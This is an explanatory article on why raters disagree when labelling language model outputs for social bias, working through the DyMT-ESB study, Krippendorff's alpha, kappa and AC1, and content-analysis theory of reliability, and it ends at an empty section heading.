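# Rater disagreement about social bias in language model outputs: what reliability theory supports and where its one-correct-category assumption fails

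## How people rate model outputs for social bias

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce text that stereotypes, insults or unfairly treats particular groups of people. To measure how often a model does this, researchers usually ask people to read a sample of its outputs and mark the biased ones. These readers often disagree. Researchers usually treat the disagreement as error and settle it by majority vote. This practice has roots in content analysis, a social-science method of sorting texts into categories to count and compare them. A growing number of researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds and studies language software, argue that some of this disagreement is worth keeping.

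### What counts as social bias

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), gives a widely used definition of social bias as a difference in treatment or outcomes between social groups that grows out of long-standing inequalities of power. This includes stereotypes and derogatory language, which harm how people see a group, and discrimination, which leaves members of the group worse off.

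In one invented example, a user asks for a present for an elderly neighbour, and the model stereotypes old people by advising against anything with a screen because they cannot cope with technology. In another, a model describing a crowded hostel demeans migrants by writing that they have "infested" the building, which likens them to vermin. Unequal treatment is harder to see because each reply can look unbiased alone. If Daniel and Danielle send the same message asking what salary to request for the same job, and the model suggests 70,000 to him and 62,000 to her, a rater has to see both replies to notice the bias. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) reports a similar case from its tests, in which Grok-4 advised a male company founder to take a larger share and a role with authority, but advised a female founder to take an equal share and a role in team building.

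Researchers disagree about what counts as social bias. For example, a reply might praise Asian students as naturally good at mathematics. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), a pair of bias tests in Spanish and Catalan, covers only negative generalisations, so it excludes this compliment. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) would count it. The paper argues that stereotypes often look neutral or even kind, and that they can do harm even when the trait they assign is accurate. Gallegos and colleagues call bias a subjective and normative term. Raters therefore need instructions, which reflect someone's choice about what to count as bias.

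### From outputs to a bias rate

*DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) tests for bias that surfaces over the course of a conversation, and the study includes every step of the usual procedure. A second language model plays the user. It receives a stereotype such as "women are emotional" and steers the conversation towards that subject, but is instructed not to state the stereotype outright. It writes each new question in response to the tested model's last answer. With 240 stereotypes, six tested models, two styles of questioning and five turns per conversation, the test yields 14,400 replies.

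Reading all the replies would take too long, so the researchers draw a sample. Each item that people judge is one reply, read together with the question that prompted it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Position* how a social scientist would measure demeaning text in model outputs. They point out that the choice of sample determines whether the results hold beyond the sampled items. Hida and colleagues drew 25 conversations at random, which gave them 125 items.

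The next step is to write a codebook, the instructions that define the categories and explain how to apply them. Wallach and colleagues recommend that it include examples and counterexamples of each pattern to look for, and that researchers pilot it to expose ambiguities. The DyMT-ESB codebook has two categories, biased and not biased. A reply counts as biased if it states or endorses a derogatory or stereotypical claim about a group, or if it merely validates, normalises or justifies the stereotype under test. It does not count as biased if it mentions the stereotype in order to reject it. Factual generalisations are exempt unless they unfairly characterise, devalue or restrict the group.

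Raters are the people who apply the codebook (content analysts call them "coders" and computational linguists call them "annotators"). For demeaning text, Wallach and colleagues consider sociolinguists, who know how to spot linguistic patterns; members of the groups in question, who have lived experience; and crowdworkers, who cost less but may need more training. Hida and colleagues used three raters, all authors of the paper. They worked without seeing one another's labels and followed the same guidelines as the study's automated judge.

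Using authors as raters saves money but risks inflating agreement. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar whose work largely sets the standard for reliability in content analysis, warns in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that raters who have a stake in a study or are close acquaintances produce deceptively high agreement. The DyMT-ESB figures may therefore be higher than three strangers would reach with the same codebook. The inflation is not certain, though. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), another study of bias in language models, four of the five raters were authors, and pairs that included the outsider agreed at least as well as pairs of authors did.

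After collecting the labels, researchers compute how much the raters agree. All three DyMT-ESB raters gave the same label to 74 percent of the items, which leaves about 33 items with a two-to-one vote. Raw percentages overstate agreement when one label is rare, because raters who nearly always answer "not biased" will often match by chance. Researchers therefore report an agreement coefficient, which corrects for chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Hida and colleagues report 0.76 on Gwet's AC1 and, in an appendix, 0.35 on Fleiss' kappa.

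Both scores are calculated from the same labels, but they differ because they estimate chance agreement differently. The published figures imply that two raters agreed on about 82 percent of the items on average, and that the average rater labeled about 20 of the 125 items biased. From those numbers, Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement at roughly 73 percent and AC1 at roughly 27 percent. Hida and colleagues prefer AC1 because, they argue, kappa can mislead when one label is much rarer than the other. That choice is defensible, but a reader who sees only the AC1 score of 0.76 is unlikely to guess that the raters disagreed on a quarter of the items.

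The researchers then merge the labels, replacing the several labels on each item with one. For categories they usually take the majority vote, and for numerical scores the average, as in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*. Plank (2022) called merging the most widely adopted way to handle disagreement in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*. Xu and Jurgens (2026) still describe majority voting as common practice in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the alternatives. A majority label doesn't show whether the raters split two to one or all agreed.

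Merged labels can supply a bias rate directly, as the share of items whose majority label is "biased". Large studies more often use them to check an automated judge, a language model that labels outputs in place of people. The judge in DyMT-ESB matched the human majority on 79 percent of the items, with an AC1 of 0.70 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.31 (Cohen's kappa is similar to Fleiss' kappa but compares two sources of labels). The judge and the majority disagreed on about 26 items, more than the roughly 20 that an average rater had called biased. Hida and colleagues interpret the result as moderate consistency and as support for using the judge. Their main finding, based on the judge's labels for the full set, is that between 9 and 26 percent of five-turn conversations contained at least one biased reply, depending on the model and the style of questioning.

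In the study's second phase, each rater returned only to the items where their own label differed from the judge's, read the judge's label and its stated reasons, and decided whether that label was acceptable. With these decisions counted, the match between the human majority and the judge rose from 79 to 97 percent, and Fleiss' kappa among the raters rose from 0.35 to 0.68. The match with the judge could not have fallen, because raters did not revisit labels that already agreed with it. Hida and colleagues therefore present the second phase as a supplementary look at ambiguous cases and warn against reading it as an independent measure of agreement. Also, a rater who accepted the judge's label did not necessarily reject their own first label. Some raters may have noticed a mistake of their own, and others may have concluded that either label was acceptable, but the published scores do not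 separate these cases.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which one can rely on data for analysis. Krippendorff notes that nobody can observe it directly until something goes wrong, so content analysts infer it from agreement between independent raters. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) ask whether the data come from the quirks of particular people or from properties of the texts on which others could also agree. If raters working independently from the same codebook reach the same labels, other raters could probably do so too, and the labels do not depend on who assigned them.

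Hayes and Krippendorff recommend Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed to chance-expected disagreement. On two-category data such as the DyMT-ESB labels, its value is very close to that of Fleiss' kappa. Researchers often set a minimum for their chosen coefficient and discard data that fall below it. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of how a model's reasoning leads to biased answers, dropped two kinds of label with a kappa below 0.3 to leave a more reliable basis for inference.

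Data are valid if they measure what the researchers say they measure, and raters can agree perfectly on data that are not valid. Wallach and colleagues imagine a codebook for demeaning text that leaves out the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", an omission that disabled people might well point out. Raters who followed that codebook faithfully would agree very closely and miss every such remark. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, argues more generally that high agreement is necessary but not sufficient, because readers also need to know whose judgement set the standard and whether that standard captures what is being studied.

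### When raters split

One of the conversations that Hida and colleagues print tests the stereotype that people with unconventional looks cannot find love. In the fourth turn, the simulated user asks whether such people are often overlooked. The model replies that they very likely are, and attributes this to narrow beauty standards spread by media and fashion. Two raters called the reply biased and one did not, so the majority label is "biased".

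Perhaps nobody made a mistake, because the model's answer fits the criteria for both labels. Under the judge's rules, which the raters' guidelines matched, a reply is biased if its explanations make the stereotype more credible, even without endorsing it, and not biased if it describes stigma in order to analyse or criticise it. The votes in the rest of the conversation don't look like random slips either. If the paper lists the three raters in the same order each time, one of them marked four of the five replies as biased and another marked none.

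Some disagreement does come from carelessness. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which raters gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time. Plank, who argues for taking variation seriously, distinguishes plain errors, such as lapses of attention, from plausible differences. Plank also cites work on a different task, judging what follows from a sentence, that found plausible variation in at least a fifth of the data. Either can produce a two-to-one vote, so researchers can't tell from the vote alone whether a rater made a mistake or the item has more than one plausible answer.

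Content analysts in the reliability tradition treat disagreement between raters as a sign of a fault in how the data were produced, such as a careless rater, an unsuitable one or an ambiguous codebook. They advise researchers to find and fix the fault before drawing conclusions, because labels that depend on who supplied them are poor evidence.

Perspectivists, the natural language processing researchers whose work Xu and Jurgens survey, answer that some items have more than one reasonable label and that people with different backgrounds may read the same words differently. They therefore argue that researchers should keep and use each rater's label. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) contrasts this approach with the search for a single "correct" label.

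## What Krippendorff's alpha computes

Krippendorff's alpha compares how much raters disagree about the same items with how much they would disagree if their ratings had nothing to do with the items. The formula is

alpha = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect by chance. Alpha falls below 0, the chance level, when raters disagree more than chance predicts, for instance because two of them have understood the categories in opposite ways.

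Krippendorff (1992) shows in *Recent Developments in Reliability Analysis* that both terms are averages over pairs of ratings. Dₒ is the average difference across all pairs of ratings that two raters gave to the same item. When the categories are "biased" and "not biased", a matching pair has a difference of 0 and a mismatched pair a difference of 1, so Dₒ is the share of pairs that don't match. Dₑ is the average difference across all pairs of ratings in the data, whichever items they belong to.

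Table 1 gives an invented example. Three raters from group A and three from group B judge ten model outputs.

| Items | Each of the three A raters | Each of the three B raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | not biased | not biased |
| 5–6 | biased | biased |
| 7–10 | biased | not biased |

*Table 1. Ratings of ten outputs by six raters.*

Six raters form 15 pairs on each item. On items 1 to 6 all the pairs match. On each of items 7 to 10, the three pairs inside group A match and so do the three inside group B, but the nine pairs that join an A rater to a B rater do not. Those four items therefore have a disagreement of 9/15, or 0.6, and the average over all ten items is

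Dₒ = (4 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.24.

For the chance term, count the ratings. There are 60, of which 24 are "biased" and 36 "not biased". Imagine drawing one of the 60 at random and then a second from the remaining 59. The probability that the two differ is

Dₑ = (2 × 24 × 36) / (60 × 59) = 0.488.

Alpha is then 1 − 0.24/0.488, which is 0.51. The raters disagreed about half as much as they would have if someone had shuffled their 60 ratings among the items. Alpha differs from the percentage of agreement, since 76 percent of the pairs match. It also doesn't measure how many ratings are correct, because the calculation doesn't use correct answers. Even the 40 percent share of "biased" ratings used in Dₑ comes from the raters, since nobody has an independent count of how many outputs are biased.

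### The coincidence table

Listing the pairs by hand becomes tedious with more raters or more categories. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, organises them in a coincidence table with one row and one column for each category. Each pair goes in twice, once in each order, so a pair of "biased" and "not biased" adds to two cells. Each ordered pair counts as 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of ratings on that item, to keep items with many ratings from having too much influence. An item with six ratings has 30 ordered pairs, each counting as one fifth, so it adds 6 to the table, one for each rating.

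Items 1 to 4 together add 24 to the cell where both ratings are "not biased", and items 5 and 6 together add 12 to the cell where both are "biased". Each of the four divided items adds 1.2 to each of these cells and 1.8 to each of the two mismatch cells.

| | not biased | biased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **not biased** | 28.8 | 7.2 | 36 |
| **biased** | 7.2 | 16.8 | 24 |
| **Total** | 36 | 24 | 60 |

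The two mismatch cells hold 14.4 of the 60, which again gives a Dₒ of 0.24. With two categories, a shortcut for alpha is 1 − (n − 1)m/(ab), where n is the number of ratings, m is the value in one mismatch cell, and a and b are the two category totals. Here that is 1 − (59 × 7.2)/(36 × 24), or 0.51.

The coincidence table does not show who gave which rating. The more familiar contingency table does, because its rows belong to one rater and its columns to another, but it needs another dimension for each additional rater. Krippendorff calls that format a major obstacle to measuring agreement among more than two people, and abandoned it. Leaving out the raters' identities is also deliberate, because alpha is meant to indicate whether other raters could reproduce the data and so treats raters as interchangeable. Alpha for Table 1 would therefore still be 0.51 if a different trio of raters had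 given the three "biased" votes on each of items 7 to 10.

### Missing ratings and unequal disagreements

In large projects few raters see every item, but alpha can use whatever pairs of ratings exist. An item with four ratings adds 4 to the coincidence table and an item with three adds 3, but an item with one adds nothing because there is no other rating to compare it with. Krippendorff gives an example with four raters and twelve items in which 41 of the 48 possible ratings exist. Forty of them count, because only one rater judged the last item.

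Alpha can be computed with any pattern of missing ratings, but the result may not mean much if the ratings are missing from the difficult items. Suppose the B raters in Table 1 had skipped items 7 to 10. Those items would each have three ratings, all "biased", and alpha would be a perfect 1.

Some studies ask for a degree of bias instead of a yes or no. A rater who calls an output "slightly biased" is then closer to one who calls it "moderately biased" than to one who calls it "not biased at all" or "extremely biased". Alpha handles this with a difference function, which sets how much each kind of mismatch counts towards both Dₒ and Dₑ:

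- On a nominal scale, where the categories are mere names, every mismatch counts as 1.
- On an interval scale, where the steps between numbers are equal, a mismatch counts as the square of the gap. Scores of 1 and 2 differ by 1, and scores of 1 and 4 by 9.
- On an ordinal scale the categories have an order but no fixed distances, so the distance depends on how many ratings lie between them. Add up the ratings in the two categories and in any that lie between, subtract half of those in the two categories themselves, and square the result. If the first three ranks hold 9, 13 and 10 ratings, the first and third are 32 − 9.5 = 22.5 apart, which counts as 506.

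The choice of difference function can change alpha considerably. For the twelve-item example, Krippendorff obtains 0.74 with the nominal function, 0.82 with the ordinal one and 0.85 with the interval one. The gap is wider in an example from Hayes and Krippendorff. Five raters read 40 newspaper articles about an election and placed the challenger on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. The ordinal alpha is 0.76 but the nominal alpha is 0.48, because most disagreements were by a single step, and the nominal function counts these as heavily as disagreements of three steps.

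Researchers therefore need to choose the distance function based on what the scale means, before they see which one gives the better score. Artstein and Poesio (2008) warn in their survey of these coefficients, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, that where no natural distance between labels exists, several choices may be defensible and the resulting alphas are hard to interpret. This problem doesn't arise with only two categories, because all these functions then give the same alpha.

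### The 0.667 and 0.800 conventions

Content analysts commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.800 and draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.800. By these conventions, a researcher would discard the ratings in Table 1.

Both numbers go back to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 to a comment there about one use of coded data in content analysis. When researchers correlated two hand-coded variables, the correlations tended not to be significant if reliability was below 0.8. Carletta brought the convention into computational linguistics in 1996, and it soon became the usual target there.

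Artstein and Poesio point out that the textbook allowed only "highly tentative and cautious" conclusions at the lower limit, and that its readers have been less cautious. Krippendorff later treated 0.800 as the minimum for any serious purpose, and called even that "a pretty low standard". Many medical researchers use a more lenient scale, published by Landis and Koch in 1977, on which 0.51 counts as moderate agreement.

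Krippendorff cautions that the minimum alpha should depend on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do. A low alpha is acceptable for a team choosing which of two draft codebooks to pilot next, but a company using the ratings to decide whether a model may screen job applicants should require a high one.

Alpha computed from a sample is also only an estimate, so a score just above the cutoff may be there by luck. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of random samples from the pairs of ratings in the data, computing alpha for each, and looking at the spread. For the newspaper articles, 95 percent of the resampled alphas lay between 0.71 and 0.81. The estimated probability that the true alpha was below 0.70 was about 1 percent, and the probability that it was below 0.80 was about 95 percent. Hayes and Krippendorff consider the usual significance test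 of whether agreement is better than chance irrelevant here, because raters can easily beat chance and still produce data too poor to use.

According to Reidsma and Carletta, Krippendorff's argument for the 0.8 rule also requires the disagreement to be random noise, a condition that users often forget. They tested this with simulated data, where the true labels are known. They created 3,000 items with five possible labels, added errors to imitate a human rater, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest. When the errors were random, the network learned to ignore them, even at low levels of agreement. When the simulated rater overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and scored misleadingly well against test labels that contained the same mistake. If the real pattern in the data was weak, this happened even with a kappa above 0.8.

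In every disagreement in Table 1, the A raters say "biased" and the B raters say "not biased", so the disagreement isn't random either. Alpha alone doesn't show this pattern, whether its value is 0.51 or 0.85.

### What other coefficients assume about chance

Alpha has many competitors, and most of them differ in how they define chance. Percent agreement makes no allowance for it. That makes it hard to compare across studies, because raters who label at random will agree on half the items if there are two equally likely categories, but on only a third if there are three. The usual correction is

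(Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

where Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ the agreement to expect by chance. The result is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved. Scott's pi, Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa all use this formula with different versions of Aₑ. The table below applies them to Table 1, first to one rater from each group and then to all six.

| Coefficient | Assumption about raters who label by chance | One A and one B rater | All six raters |
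|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | None | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Scott's pi | Both draw labels from one shared pool | 0.17 | two raters only |
| Cohen's kappa | Each draws from a pool of their own past labels | 0.29 | two raters only |
| Fleiss' kappa | All draw from one shared pool | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | All draw from one shared pool, without putting labels back | 0.21 | 0.51 |

Rater A called six of the ten outputs biased and rater B called two, so they used the label in 8 of their 20 ratings, or 40 percent. Scott's pi uses this shared rate for both raters, which gives an expected chance agreement of 0.4² + 0.6² = 52 percent. Cohen's kappa uses their individual rates of 60 and 20 percent, which gives (0.6 × 0.2) + (0.4 × 0.8) = 44 percent. Because its expected agreement is lower, kappa is higher than pi for the same ratings.

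Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a serious flaw, because when one rater systematically says "biased" more often than another, the data are less trustworthy but kappa rises. Artstein and Poesio agree that a shared pool is right for judging whether other raters could reproduce the data, but think kappa measures something different and useful. For example, if an optimistic and a pessimistic financial analyst both advise buying a stock, their agreement is more convincing than that of two optimists. They also say that the two versions rarely differ much in practice, and that the gap shrinks as the number of raters grows.

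Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, to several raters. It differs slightly from alpha because alpha draws the second rating from those left after the first is drawn, which corrects for small samples. The correction is less than 0.01 with 60 ratings and negligible with several hundred.

### When biased outputs are rare

Suppose two raters judge 100 outputs and both label only output 17 as biased. Alpha is 1. If the second rater instead labels no outputs as biased, the raters still agree on 99 of the 100, but alpha drops to 0.

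Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) called this behaviour a paradox in *High agreement but low Kappa*. It affects alpha as much as kappa, and it matters for social bias ratings because most replies from a current model are not biased.

Critics object, with some justification, that alpha depends on the mix of items being rated, when a coefficient should measure only how well people rate. Suppose two raters each catch 80 percent of biased outputs and wrongly flag 5 percent of the others, and their errors are independent. If half the outputs are biased, the raters will agree on 79 percent of items and alpha will be about 0.58. If only 5 percent are biased, agreement will rise to 89 percent but alpha will fall to about 0.33. Quarfoot and Levine (2016), in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, consider this sensitivity a limitation of both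 alpha and Fleiss' kappa. They recommend coefficients that vary less with the mix of items, including AC2, a version of Gwet's AC1 for graded scales.

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 on the assumption that raters agree by chance only when they guess, and guess only on hard items. AC1 estimates how much they guess from how evenly they spread their labels. If they use both labels equally often, AC1 puts chance agreement at 50 percent, as Fleiss' kappa does. As one label becomes rare, AC1's estimate of chance agreement falls towards zero, while the estimate used in Fleiss' kappa rises towards 100 percent. For the two imaginary raters, AC1 rises from 0.59 to 0.87 when biased outputs become rare.

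Krippendorff replies that there is no paradox. Reliable raters can tell the categories apart, and raters who almost always use one label have given very little evidence that they can. Artstein and Poesio defend low scores on similar grounds. When one category dominates, people can agree most of the time without discriminating at all, so the test is whether they agree on the rare category. They also show that when one category is rare and disagreements are few, pi and kappa approximately equal the share of items one rater put in the rare category that the other rater also put there.

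When only 5 percent of the outputs are biased, for example, more than half of the imaginary raters' "biased" labels are false alarms. The raters are as skilled as before, but their labels are less useful for identifying the biased outputs.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) show the same thing with real texts in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies and independently labelled them for a concept such as fiscal policy or negative campaigning. In the four sets where fewer than 14 percent of the labels were positive, raw agreement was above 85 percent but alpha was below 0.45. The next table shows two of those sets and two others. The agreement and alpha values are from the paper, and the last three columns are approximate values derived from them.

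| Concept | Raw agreement | Alpha | Share of the rarer label | How often a second rater confirms it | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal policy | 88% | 0.73 | 34% | 82% | 0.78 |
| Western dysfunction | 89% | 0.39 | 10% | 45% | 0.86 |
| Commercial issues | 90% | 0.37 | 9% | 42% | 0.88 |
| Negative campaigning | 99% | 0.87 | 5% | 88% | 0.99 |

The first three sets have nearly the same raw agreement. But when one rater applied the rarer label, a second rater agreed about four times in five in the fiscal policy set and less than half the time in the next two. Alpha reflects that difference, whereas AC1 ranks the three sets in the opposite order. Alpha can also be high when a category is rare. The set in the last row had the least common rarer label of all, but its alpha was still 0.87 because the raters nearly always applied that label to the same texts.

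For studies of social bias, alpha's defenders therefore have the better argument, because these studies are usually about the rare label.

In the DyMT-ESB ratings, when one rater called a reply biased, another agreed only about 45 percent of the time. That rate is closer to the study's Fleiss' kappa of 0.35 than to its AC1 of 0.76.

Scores for rare categories can be unstable, as critics say. Nakamura and colleagues note that with only 100 texts, changing a single label can move alpha dramatically. Choosing another coefficient hides this problem, and only more examples of the rare category can solve it. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide from the text-analysis software maker ATLAS.ti, offers the rule of thumb that a sample should be large enough for two raters to agree on each category at least five times by chance alone. If each rater labels 10 percent of outputs as biased, they will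 agree on that label by chance in 1 percent of cases, so the sample needs 500 outputs, or 2,000 if each labels only 5 percent as biased.

Researchers can save effort by picking outputs that are likely to be biased, but the resulting alpha may not apply to the full set. For this reason, Hayes and Krippendorff ask for a sample that is at least approximately random. The two imaginary raters would have an alpha of 0.58 on a sample in which half the outputs were biased, but 0.33 on the full set.

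## What content analysis says about subjective judgements

Content analysts have been rating newspapers, advertisements and broadcasts for decades, and many of the qualities they rate require judgement. They accept that raters interpret what they read, but they expect different raters to arrive at the same interpretation, and they think this needs more careful testing when the categories are subjective.

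### Manifest and latent content

Early content analysts tried to avoid the problem by restricting the method to what a text plainly contains. Bernard Berelson defined content analysis in 1952 as "the objective, systematic, and quantitative description of the manifest content of communication". Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, describe manifest content as information on the surface of a message and latent content as what lies beneath it. For example, raters code manifest content when they check whether a reply contains the word "vermin", and latent content when they judge whether it treats migrants as less than human.

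In *Traditional, Interpretive, and Reception Based Content Analyses*, Ahuvia (2001) recounts that early content analysts, in the 1930s and 1940s, found it extremely hard to get raters to agree on latent content, meaning content beyond explicit statements. Berelson asked what reliability was worth if analysts had to "lose all our insights" to get it.

In 1999 Potter and Levine-Donnerstein divided latent content into two kinds. Raters identify pattern content by looking for a combination of cues in the text, but for projective content they have to use their own understanding of the world to decide what the cues mean. Suppose a model writes a hundred job references. A rater could check whether the letters for women focus on personality and the letters for men on achievements. No single word is enough to show this pattern, but the rater can point to the cues that make it up. Deciding whether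 one of the letters is condescending requires a projective judgement.

"This output is biased" can be a judgement of any of these kinds, depending on the codebook. If a model gives Daniel and Danielle different salary advice, the rater only has to compare two numbers, although someone must first decide that a gap counts as bias. With the DyMT-ESB codebook, raters can usually point to the words that reject a stereotype, but to decide whether a reply normalises one, they have to imagine what it would make seem normal, and to whom. That judgement is projective, as are most judgements that a text demeans someone.

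Potter and Levine-Donnerstein argue that projective ratings still need agreement tests. In a passage that Lombard and colleagues quote, Potter and Levine-Donnerstein write that subjectivity "only increases the importance" of showing that judgements are intersubjective, meaning that different raters reach the same judgements independently. If raters share a reading, readers of the research will probably recognise it too. Potter and Levine-Donnerstein also argue that researchers should think about reliability and validity differently for each kind of content, and that experts need not always set the standard for a correct rating.

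Ahuvia doubts that the border between manifest and latent content is sharp. Even recognising black marks on paper as a word is an interpretation, but people do it so often and so similarly that they don't notice. In one of Ahuvia's examples, an advertisement shows a car painter wearing a white hairnet pushed to one side. Next to a line that compares the cars to art, the hairnet looks like a French beret and the man looks like an artist. In another setting, the same hairnet wouldn't suggest this. If Ahuvia is right, content is manifest because nearly everyone interprets it the same way.

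### Krippendorff's theory of reliability

Krippendorff, the leading defender of agreement tests, rejects the idea that every text has one true meaning. In *Content Analysis* (2004), he criticises the "container metaphor", in which authors put content into messages and readers take it out unchanged. He writes that analysts who relied on this picture settled the problem of multiple interpretations "by fiat" and so had no need to explain how they had reached their own. AcaWiki's *Content analysis*, a page of excerpts from the book, includes the statement that texts have no "reader-independent" qualities.

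Krippendorff argues for relying on agreement because researchers cannot check whether ratings are accurate. They would have to compare the ratings with what the text is really like, but nobody can describe a text without reading it, so any description would be one more reading. His 1992 paper therefore calls accuracy in this sense "unascertainable in principle". Researchers can still check whether other people who follow the same procedure produce the same data. If no rater has special authority, the only defensible claim about the "true nature" of the data rests on what all the raters agree they see.

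This argument doesn't justify majority voting. When raters split two to one, calling the third rater wrong gives the other two the special authority that Krippendorff says no one has. For the DyMT-ESB reply about people with unconventional looks, his reasoning supports only the conclusion that the procedure did not produce a reproducible label.

Krippendorff distinguishes three measures of reliability by what each one compares.

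| Measure | What the researcher compares | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | A rater's labels with the same rater's later labels for the same items | Inconsistency within a rater |
| Replicability | The labels of different raters who work independently from the same instructions | Inconsistency within raters and disagreement between them |
| Accuracy | The labels with a trusted standard | Both of these, and any systematic leaning in the labels |

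Stability is the weakest evidence of reliability, because a rater who calls every compliment to a social group biased, both today and next month, is perfectly stable. Accuracy, the strongest evidence, means matching a standard that people already trust, such as an agreed set of answers, so it can be measured even if nobody can compare ratings with reality itself. Because such standards rarely exist, and one that covered every item would make raters unnecessary, Krippendorff settles on replicability.

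Hida and colleagues in effect tested their automated judge's accuracy by comparing it with the human majority. But the three human raters had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.35, so a mismatch with their majority was weak evidence that the judge had made a mistake.

### Requirements for raters

Krippendorff sets conditions that raters must meet before their agreement counts as evidence of replicability:

- They work independently and do not discuss the task with one another.
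- They all receive the same written instructions, and no other guidance.
- Their qualifications are common enough for other people to replace them freely.
- They represent the reading abilities of all the stakeholders "whose actions depend on the data generated", and there are enough of them to cover the stakeholders' diversity. Two may be too few.
- The researcher can describe any training well enough for others to repeat it.

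Content analysis aims for raters who are interchangeable when they follow the same written instructions, so that outsiders can understand the data. Someone who finds the label "biased" in a published dataset should be able to tell from the instructions what sort of reply it stands for. If the raters settled hard cases by talking them over, the labels depend on understandings that nobody wrote down. Krippendorff therefore regards discussion and consensus as sources of misleadingly high agreement. Lombard and colleagues also note that a researcher with interchangeable raters can divide a large job among many of them.

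The stakeholders in a test of social bias include the company deciding whether to release the model, the people who will use it, and the groups it may stereotype. A panel drawn from all of them can disagree in more ways than a panel of similar people, and alpha counts all of that disagreement as unreliability. The six raters in Table 1 had an alpha of 0.51. Alpha would have been 1 if the researcher had hired only the three A raters or only the three B raters, but the bias rate would have been 60 percent with the A raters and 20 percent with the B raters.

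Krippendorff warns that departures from his conditions inflate agreement, and a panel of people who think alike is such a departure. On this view 0.51 is the informative figure, because stakeholders can learn from it that they do not all mean the same thing by "biased". Agreement is harder to reach with a diverse panel but more meaningful, so it is consistent to ask for varied raters and then require them to agree.

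Krippendorff acknowledges that raters may interpret the same document differently, but describes the result as data with "conflicting accounts" of what they were supposed to record. He lists unequal qualifications, "uncommon prejudices", and ambiguous or inappropriate instructions as causes, and calls these influences irrelevant. He does not list the case where two competent groups understand the instructions but read the reply differently. He asks for a range of readers and stakeholders, but does not discuss what to do if such a panel keeps disagreeing because of its members' social positions.

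The word "uncommon" also matters, because a prejudice that the whole panel shares doesn't lower alpha. If every rater thinks it sensible to advise old people against using any device with a screen, they will agree that the advice is not biased.

### Items with more than one category

Some disagreement arises only because raters have to choose a single category. In his 1992 paper Krippendorff proposed a version of alpha for raters who may give one item several. It uses the same basic formula, but it no longer treats each pair of ratings as a simple match or mismatch. For categories without an order, the difference between two raters on an item is

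1 − 2 × (categories that both gave) / (categories the first gave + categories the second gave)

Suppose two raters can label a reply "reinforces a stereotype", "criticises prejudice", or both. The table shows how they might judge three replies.

| Reply | What rater 1 sees | What rater 2 sees | Difference if each must choose one category | Difference if each may give both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Both | Both | 0 or 1, depending on their choices | 0 |
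| Y | Both | Only criticism | 0 or 1, depending on rater 1's choice | 0.33 |
| Z | Only reinforcement | Only criticism | 1 | 1 |

The two raters understand reply X in the same way. If the form allowed each of them only one category, they could still pick different ones, and that disagreement would come from the form. Multi-valued alpha removes it. The raters gave reply Y three labels in total, and two of these are the same category, so the difference is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

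Allowing raters to give two categories changes nothing for reply Z, because each rater finds only one category in the text and they find different ones. The same is true of Table 1 if the A raters see only bias in outputs 7 to 10 and the B raters see none. Everyone then gives one category per output, so the new coefficient reduces to the ordinary one and alpha is still 0.51.

Expected disagreement is harder to calculate when raters can give several categories, because it depends on how many they tend to give as well as which ones. Krippendorff and Craggs (2016), in *The Reliability of Multi-Valued Coding of Data*, developed the measure further and wrote that researchers had previously had no practical way to assess the reliability of texts with multiple interpretations. Drake (2026), in *Krippendorff's Alpha for Multi-Valued Data*, documents a program that does the calculation and accepts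 any number of categories per rating, including none. The program distinguishes a rater who found that no category applied to an item from one who never saw it. This distinction is useful for a codebook that lists kinds of harm, because many replies will contain none of them.

Two problems remain even when raters can assign sets of categories. First, if all raters agree that a reply both reinforces a stereotype and criticises prejudice, the researcher still has to decide whether to count it in the bias rate. Second, each additional reading must also be reproducible. Krippendorff (2004), in *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data*, insists that even multiple interpretations need to be "replicable by other researchers". If only one group of raters notices an insult, their reading still lowers alpha.

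Krippendorff is stricter in his later advice for users of the ATLAS.ti software, which draws on the 2019 edition of his textbook. He groups categories into domains, such as colours or emotions, and asks raters to choose only one category from each. He attributes double choices within a domain to carelessness, uncertainty or ambiguous instructions, and advises researchers to correct them before publishing an agreement score. "Reinforces a stereotype" and "criticises prejudice" could perhaps belong to separate domains, which would let a rater choose both. But "biased" and "not biased" must share a domain, so in the simplest and most common kind of codebook, a rater who sees a case for both labels still has to pick one.

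### Asking for an opinion or setting a standard

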